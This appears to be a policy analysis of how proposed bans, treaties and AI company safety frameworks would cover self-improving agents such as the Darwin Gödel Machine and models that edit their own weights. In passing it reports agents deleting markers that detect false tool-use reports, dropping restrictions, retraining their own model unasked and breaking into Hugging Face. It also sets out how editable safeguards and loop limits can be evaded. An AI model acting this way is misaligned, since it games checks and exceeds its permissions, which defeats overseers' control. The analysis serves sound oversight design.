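The wording is broad because it concerns what a system is *able* to do, though it is hard to say exactly how broad. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise describes a ban on developing systems that can improve autonomously. On a strict reading, a coding agent with permission to edit its own files would already be banned, even if it never used that permission.

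It is also unclear what counts as meaningful human approval, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes. Researchers started every run of the DGM on purpose, so they in one sense approved it, but the agents then made 80 rounds of changes without anyone approving each one. If starting a run is enough, the red line prohibits almost nothing that a developer does deliberately, but if every edit needs approval, it prohibits the DGM as built.

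The Rome Declaration of July 2026 is narrower. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, it calls for preventing "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" unless there are means to monitor and, if necessary, halt it. The declaration would probably allow the DGM, because it ran in isolated environments with time limits, its archive recorded every change, and its researchers could switch it off. It is also doubtful that the DGM's improvement was recursive, since nobody has shown that its later agents were better at modifying themselves.

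### Rules triggered by AI that improves AI, or by capability

A rule can also apply when one AI system works on another. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, includes the condition that no AIs improve other AIs. Its writers said in an online discussion that this condition covers only "found systems", meaning AI systems found by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. A trained model is clearly a found system. A scaffold written by a model is harder to classify, because no person wrote it but it is still ordinary code.

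Representative George Whitesides's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the most relevant title of the nine, but it would not forbid anything. It concerns agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology tests frontier systems before release. Each agreement would have to let the institute ask how far the developer had used AI to build the system, including how much of that work no human had reviewed. The testing would have to cover the system's ability to do AI research autonomously.

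The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the risky research to safety work or new uses of AI.

The ninth proposal would ban systems based on what they can do, whether that ability comes from the weights or the scaffold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's 2026 bill, describes a ban on any system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. If a few days of scaffold rewriting would bring a model to that level, the model would arguably be illegal before anyone wrote the scaffold. But it is hard to know in advance whether rewriting would achieve this, because the best scaffold found so far gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The bill would also pause advanced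 AI development until a new regulator is running, but the summary does not specify whether the pause includes work on scaffolds.

### One edit under four kinds of rule

The DGM's seed agent could edit files only by overwriting them whole, and a later agent added a tool that replaces a single passage. Suppose each of the four systems made this edit to itself or to the agent it was improving. The table shows whether a rule with each kind of trigger would apply, if starting a run does not count as approving every edit and a scaffold is part of an AI system.

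| System | Training above a size limit | Any change to weights | Self-improvement without approval | AI improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta Agent Search | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Gödel Agent, no calls to another model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gödel Agent, with calls to another model | No | No, unless replacing a model counts | Yes | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | No | Yes | Yes |

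Both weight-based rules fail in the same way for every system. The new editor is Python code. The agent calls the same model before and after the edit, and no training takes place. Yet in the DGM's run, the agent with the new editor scored about twice as high as the seed.

In STOP, the improver would write the new tool into its own code and use it in the next round. This is self-improvement in the plain sense, because the program changes itself. It is just as clearly a case of one AI system, GPT-4, improving another, the agent built around it.

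Meta Agent Search is the hardest case for a rule about self-improvement. Its designer agent would put the new editor into a new agent rather than into its own code, so it would not improve *itself*. The Beijing wording also covers creating new systems of similar or greater abilities. But the designer ran on GPT-4o and most of the agents it wrote ran on the weaker GPT-3.5, so whether their abilities count as similar or greater depends on how a plain strong model is compared with a weak model in a good scaffold. A rule about AI improving AI avoids this question because it applies whether or not the improver and the improved system are the same.

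The Gödel Agent would replace the old editing function with the new one in working memory. If it did only that, its model would stay the same, as in STOP. But when it could also call other models, its scores jumped because it began sending questions to GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5. A ban on changing weights would miss that switch, but a rule requiring a record of which weights an agent uses would catch it, because the two models have different weights.

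The DGM wrote the new editor into a copy of its own code, and the agents descended from that copy used it to fix bugs and to modify their own code further. Both broader rules cover this.

These verdicts depend on what counts as the AI system. The Senate bill defines an AI system as a "particular model, program, or tool", a definition that covers an agent's scaffold. The House draft defines an AI model as its weights. If a ban on self-improvement used the House draft's definition, STOP and the DGM would not count as having improved themselves, because their models never changed. A ban that looks broad would in practice cover only changes to weights.

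Every entry in the column for AI improving AI is yes only under a literal reading of the phrase. Under *A Narrow Path*, the answer would depend on whether model-written code counts as a found system. Under the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a university group could run the DGM and report nothing, because the Act requires disclosures only about what frontier developers do when building frontier systems.

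A literal rule would also cover a lot of ordinary work. If a programmer asks an AI assistant to fix a coding agent's clumsy file editor, the resulting edit could be identical to the DGM's, and the rule would apply because one AI system has improved another. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* cites Anthropic's report that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026. One reader of *A Narrow Path* made a related objection, that its condition on AI improving AI would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful.

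### A model that edits its own weights

A ban on training can also miss changes to the weights themselves. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights and asked it to find and correct a fault in its own performance. Its best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen.

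The model worked in a Python session that blocked the computing of gradients, which ordinary training uses to decide how to move each weight. It could read its graded answers to practice problems, run itself up to 20 times, and inspect its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for every piece of text. One tool let it weaken what a weight matrix W contributes to the hidden state in a chosen direction u:

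W′ = W − αuuᵀW

Here α is the fraction to remove. If W contributes 4 units in the direction u and α is 0.25, the edited matrix contributes 3, and its contributions at right angles to u stay the same. The model could then answer the same problems with the old and new weights, using the same random seeds, and keep the edit only if it helped. In the sessions that produced the largest gains, the system also tested the finished edit once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use, and the model then decided whether to submit it.

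Much of the gain seems to come from fixing one fault. The original model often ran out of space before it finished an answer, and the task was to make an edit that would reduce such failures. On one problem, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times and never answered, while the edited model solved it. In five of the first eight sessions with the extra test, the model submitted no edit. Every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on each other.

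Model size mattered too. The version with two billion weights made no edit, and the one with nine billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

A law that defined training as adjusting weights by gradient descent would not cover this method. MIRI's treaty defines training more widely, to include other kinds of search, and trying out edits and keeping those that test well is arguably a search. But the treaty would still not restrict these sessions, because they use so little computation. Fan and colleagues report that each of the sessions behind the largest gains took a few hours on one graphics processor. Even ten hours on an H100 at full speed comes to about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/250 of the reporting threshold.

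A ban on any change to weights would catch the edit, whatever the method. The Beijing wording would catch it too, unless the researchers gave approval and assistance by setting up the session. The House draft would treat an unauthorised change to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident". That covers a model that edits itself without permission, but not one that its developer told to do so.

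In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) also let the edited model write the next edit. In each generation, Qwen3.8-27B studied its own right and wrong answers in eight separate sessions, each of which produced a program to change the model's weights. The system tested the eight results on 500 hidden problems and kept the best one if it beat the current model. Over five generations, accuracy rose from 73.95% to 76.45% on those problems and from 76.30% to 77.75% on 500 others not used for selection.

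The five generations gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and zero points, which gives little sign that the edited models were better editors. But the experiment shows that a loop can change weights repeatedly without a training step. Its eight graphics processors, if they were H100s, would also fall below the treaty's limit for monitored clusters.

Agents may also change weights by ordinary training. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) reported that a coding agent on a routine maintenance task had retrained and replaced its own model without anyone asking it to.

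### Why regulators might still choose weights

Weights are easier to check than code. A standard program can turn a model's weights file into a short fingerprint, and changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. An inspector could record the fingerprint when a regulator approves a model and compare it with the model's fingerprint later, without judging whether a change was an improvement. Inspectors have no equally simple test for a scaffold, because developers constantly change prompts and tools, often for trivial reasons.

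A fingerprint can also raise false alarms, because rounding the weights to save memory changes it. More seriously, an inspector could easily misread a match as showing that the agent is no more capable than before, when it shows only that nobody has retrained the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about three times as many SWE-bench tasks in the DGM's best scaffold as in its seed scaffold, and the model's fingerprint would have been identical both times. The check also needs access to the weights. A customer who rents a closed model sees only its name, so the inspector would have to go to the company that runs it.

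Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they need many connected chips and a great deal of electricity. The draft treaty proposes inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and heat, and rerunning declared work to see whether the results match. It would also allow limits on how fast chips can exchange data, to help inspectors distinguish prohibited training from inference (running a finished model). Inspectors could use these physical measures to enforce a ban on large-scale training, but not a ban on "self-improvement".

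Scaffold rewriting, however, consists of inference and ordinary computing, which this kind of monitoring is meant to allow. The DGM's researchers rented access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and o3-mini, so they needed no AI chips of their own. A smaller rerun in 2026 with a cheaper model cost only about $45. Inspectors could visit the large data centres where the rented models run, but a self-improving agent's requests would look much like those of any other customer fixing a bug. A reader of *A Narrow Path* made the more general objection that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily block progress in algorithms.

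The strongest argument for framing a ban around weights is that the largest gains may require new weights. If scaffold rewriting can improve a fixed model only so much, a ban on training limits the total gain, even though it catches none of the edits. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, newer models in a plain scaffold have far surpassed the DGM's best agent. Better weights may also make scaffold rewriting more productive. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* describes a study in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat more structured methods when the model was strong but lost to them when it was medium-strength.

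A ban on training could also interrupt a longer loop. Suppose an agent rewrites its scaffold, becomes better at AI research and finds a way to train a stronger model. Someone still has to train that model, and a large enough training run would fall under the ban even if no one had noticed the earlier edits.

This works less well if the research makes training more efficient, because a smaller run could then produce the same model. MIRI's treaty restricts research into better training methods for this reason. Those restrictions could cover an agent such as AIDE², whose tasks include training models, if it worked on frontier methods. They would not cover the DGM's new file editor.

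Even if a fixed model limits how far an agent can improve, the agent may not be safe below that limit. An existing model might already be able to do serious harm in a scaffold that no one has written yet, and a ban on new training wouldn't prevent that. An agent that seems to have levelled off could also improve suddenly.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues see a similar gap in safety frameworks, the policies that govern when AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities. These frameworks already call for testing a model in a good scaffold, so that developers don't underestimate what it can do at the time of the test. But they schedule new assessments around training, so an agent could rewrite its scaffold many times before anyone tested it again.

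## Could a rule track changes to code instead?

A scaffold-based rule would apply when an agent's prompts, tools or control code change. It could require a person to approve each change, require new safety tests once the changes are large enough, or limit how long an agent may keep changing itself unattended. How much any of these would add depends on what AI companies already check, and on whether scaffold changes between safety assessments go unexamined, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*.

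### When companies reassess their models

The argument fits Google DeepMind best. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, under version 3.1 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026), the company tests its models with "appropriate scaffolding", but the end of a post-training run is what triggers an assessment. If an agent rewrote its tools the next day, that would not trigger another assessment.

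For Anthropic, the argument relies on an old rule. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an October 2024 requirement to reassess after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, mentions the requirement only in its history of changes.

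Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has trained a new model. Each report covers all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, including those it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has publicly analysed.

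The 30-day rule does not depend on training, so a powerful new scaffold could in principle trigger it. But the wording compares one model with others, and a model in a new scaffold is still the same model. If Anthropic decided that the rule did not apply, the change might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, since reports can be six months apart and each can leave out the 30 days before publication.

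OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its highest threshold for self-improvement by results, such as achieving a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, so gains from better scaffolds would count. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, the framework also covers "any agentic system" that substantially advances the frontier, even if OpenAI uses it only internally. This is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to a scaffold trigger, although OpenAI decides what counts as substantial. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A later OpenAI proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, again focuses on training. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

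Companies also watch agents between assessments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring whenever its Astra model is used with tools. This monitoring would still cover an agent that had rewritten its scaffold, but it targets harmful actions such as data theft, not improvements such as a better file editor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) among its blocking measures.

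"Unexamined" is therefore too strong for Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, apart from OpenAI's discretionary clause, none of these triggers would require a new capability test just because an agent had rewritten its scaffold. The frameworks also bind only the companies that adopt them. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) ran on rented models, so these policies did not require its developers to reassess anything.

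### Approving each change

Under an approval rule, a person would have to approve an agent's change to its own scaffold before it took effect. Each change would have a record containing the code before and after, the request that prompted the change, the reviewer's name and decision, and a fingerprint of the approved version. The reviewer could work for the organisation running the agent. An outside inspector could check a sample of the decisions and confirm that the agent was running the approved version. The DGM's archive already contains much of this information.

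The rule would have to define when a change takes effect. The DGM made one new agent in each of its 80 rounds and had to run each one to test it. If the rule required approval before an agent's first run, a person would review 80 changes. If it required approval before an agent entered the archive, a person would review about 41, because the other agents could no longer edit code. If it required approval only before someone used an agent outside its isolated environment, one review of the best agent and its six changes would be enough, but the search would already be finished.

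Eighty reviews of half an hour each would take 40 hours, which is affordable for a run that cost $22,000. Delay would be a bigger problem. On SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds at a time, and each pair took about eight hours on average over the two-week run. If the run had to wait for a reviewer who checked one pair every working day, it would take eight weeks instead of two. For the 2026 rerun, which cost about $45, an hour of a reviewer's time could easily cost more than the run.

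A reviewer would be good at spotting some problems. When an agent deleted the markers that researchers used to detect false reports of tool use, the deletion was obvious in the code, even though the agent had a perfect score. Increases in ability are much harder to see. Agents 6 and 24 both gained a sensible-looking file editor, yet agent 24 scored far higher, and few reviewers could have predicted that from the code. A reviewer who has approved 79 harmless edits also may not read the eightieth carefully.

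### Testing again after a large change

A second approach would allow changes until they add up to something significant, then require a new capability test. The number of changed lines is a poor trigger for that test, because reformatting a file can change every line without affecting what the program does. The Gödel Agent's biggest improvement came mainly from calling stronger models, a change that can be made by editing a single name.

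An agent's score on a set of tasks is more informative than changes to its code. A rule could, for example, require a new safety test whenever an agent scored ten points higher than the last fully tested version. The organisation would record every version's score, the tasks and the budget. It could run the safety tests itself, with an outside evaluator checking that the record was complete and repeating some of the tests.

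The DGM's seed scored 20.0% on SWE-bench, so the first test would come at 30%. If agent 24 was the first to pass that mark, its score of 40.5% would move the next trigger to 50.5%, and the best agent, at 50.0%, would fall just short. The rule would then require one extra test in 80 rounds, which is a modest burden. It must compare each agent with the last tested version, not its parent, or an agent could gain 30 points in steps of five without ever triggering a test.

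Chance would cause some false alarms. An agent that really solves 30% of tasks has about a 6% chance of scoring 40% or more on a 60-task test, so 40 such agents would produce two or three scores that high. Rerunning the agent on other tasks before ordering a full test would remove most of these false alarms.

A trigger based on benchmark scores also has two serious weaknesses. It works only if the system produces scores, and ELITE improves agents without scoring them on tasks. For such systems, a rule would need a fallback, such as a test after every ten accepted changes. The benchmark may also measure the wrong ability, since an agent could get better at breaking into computers while its bug-fixing score stayed the same.

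It is also unclear what the full test should measure. OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement can be met by faster progress that lasts several months. One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. Anthropic has revised its definition repeatedly and acknowledges that it is hard to apply in practice. Evaluators can't measure either kind of acceleration by testing one agent for an afternoon, so they would have to use substitutes, such as a set of research tasks.

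Testing too often can also make the tests worse. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. A rule that required several full assessments during a two-week run would be far more disruptive. OpenAI's framework combines frequent automated evaluations with occasional deeper ones to check them, which seems better suited to scaffolds that change every few hours.

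### Limiting unattended loops

Regulators could instead ignore individual changes and limit how long a system may keep changing, testing and selecting agents before a person reviews the results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for American legislation. Regulators could cap scaffold rewriting by rounds, hours or money spent. The operator would record when each round began, how many candidates it produced, how the system chose between them and when a person last reviewed the results. An inspector could compare this log with the bills for renting the model.

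With a limit of ten rounds, the DGM would have stopped for review eight times, about every 42 hours, with roughly five new agents in the archive each time. The reviewer could read the combined difference between the current best agent and the best one at the previous stop, which is less work than approving every edit. But some changes would be in use before anyone saw them. If agent 24's number matches its round, it would have been available as a parent for about a day before the review at round 30.

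The rule would also have to specify whether automated monitoring counts as attendance. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is fast compared with a DGM round, which took about four hours on average. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, which would have been at most about $4,400 for the DGM. But these monitors are meant to stop dangerous behaviour, so if they counted as attendance, a system that behaved well could keep improving itself for as long as its operator liked.

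Loop limits are easy to get around if they apply to each run separately. An operator could split 80 rounds into eight runs of ten, starting each new run from the best agent of the previous one. The limit would therefore have to count rounds across all the runs in an agent's line of descent.

### The objection from ordinary software work

The main objection to all three rules is that they could cover a great deal of everyday programming, as could a literal ban on AI improving AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged production code, up from the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent in February 2025, according to a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark cited in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. Engineers increasingly specify the goal and leave the method to Claude.

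The figure does not show how much of that code belongs to agents' scaffolds, or how closely people reviewed it. But a rule that applied whenever AI wrote production code would cover most of the code at a company like Anthropic. A narrower rule could cover only code that an agent writes for itself, keeps and reuses.

| Change | Self-written | Kept | Reused by the agent | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
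| An agent drafts five fixes for one bug and submits the best | Yes | Only the best | No | No |
| An agent adds a feature to a customer's website | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An agent saves a note on how to run a project's tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent keeps a small script that isolates an unreliable test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The DGM gives itself a better file editor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
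| In AIDE², a human-built agent rewrites a different agent | No | Yes | Yes | No |

This would exempt most commercial code, because writing a website feature does not improve the agent that writes it. But the rule would still cover saved notes and small scripts, which are a normal part of working with a coding agent. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to draw this line. They point out that writing a new test is ordinary reasoning about code, but running it can work like a new tool, because it lets the agent check fixes that it could not check before.

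The narrower rule also misses AIDE², so anyone could avoid the rule by having one agent rewrite another. That makes "self-written" the wrong condition. A better rule would apply when an AI system wrote the change as part of a repeating process that keeps some changes, rejects others and continues without a person's decision. This would cover AIDE², the DGM, STOP and Meta Agent Search, and exempt the saved note. It could also cover ELITE if "rejects" includes rejection by automatic checks as well as by test scores.

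Even this version would apply to a company that lets a program tune the prompts of its customer service assistant overnight. A minimum size could exempt such cases, but a spending threshold low enough to include the DGM's $45 rerun would also include a lot of routine prompt tuning. A threshold based on the number of rounds would be harder to stay under by switching to a cheaper model, but a business could easily exceed it with a harmless system.

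### Is code easier to read than weights?

One argument for scaffold-based rules is that code is easier to read than weights. This is an advantage when changes are small. The DGM's six winning changes fit in an appendix, and a competent programmer can read them and tell which tools the agent gained. A programmer can also check the code to see which model an agent calls and whether a given restriction is still there.

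It is harder to tell from reading the code whether it works as intended. STOP, Meta Agent Search and the DGM all produced short programs that did well in selection even though parts of them did not do what they seemed to do. A reviewer who relied on names and comments would have missed these faults. Even someone who understood the code perfectly could not be sure how a fixed model would respond to it.

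Auditing gets harder as self-written code accumulates. Six changes can interact in 15 pairs, and 40 changes in 780. An auditor also needs a complete list of what to read. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, keeps an agent's tools, steps and software environment in files with version numbers, so an auditor can see what the scaffold was at the start. But as *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* points out, Inspect's unit of measurement is the task, which doesn't include a record of whether the agent expanded what it could do while it ran.

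Companies are likely to use AI to review much of the code. If its models can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development activity and use AI to analyse them for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or AI systems. It also warns that AI systems might by then be able to manipulate the evidence used to judge them. An AI reviewer can read far more code than a person, but it may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code if both come from the same model family, as agents from one family often did in the experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues. The fact that people can read code is therefore a good reason to review it early, while the changes are few, but a weaker reason to rely on review after hundreds of rounds.

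### Safeguards that the agent can edit

Zelikman and colleagues found that a small share of the programs STOP generated dropped a restriction they were meant to keep. A restriction that exists only in code an agent can rewrite is part of the scaffold, so any rewrite can remove it. The same applies to an approval step, a counter of unattended rounds or a log of changes. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to escape control. A version that skips a slow check has more time for its task, so it may score higher and be selected.

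The safeguards therefore have to run where the agent cannot modify them. Zhang and colleagues did this for the DGM's archive and its rule for choosing parents, but their detector of false tool reports relied on markers that the agents could delete.

OpenAI already has a requirement triggered by code rather than training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company began requiring stronger isolation for any research process that runs model-written code, with network controls meant to stop one compromised process from reaching the internet by itself. OpenAI reports that securing its research environments has been very expensive and has delayed its work, and that many Astra training and evaluation jobs were still paused in August. The requirement is easier to apply than a capability trigger because no one has to judge whether new code makes an agent more capable.

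An approval rule could use the same separation. A program outside the agent's control would start only versions whose fingerprints were on an approved list. That would work for the DGM, which saves each new agent as a separate copy of its code. The Gödel Agent changes its functions in working memory and leaves its files unchanged, so its fingerprint would still match after a rewrite. The outside program would have to block such edits or restart the agent from approved files every round. The agent could then no longer modify itself as it ran, which is what it was built to do.
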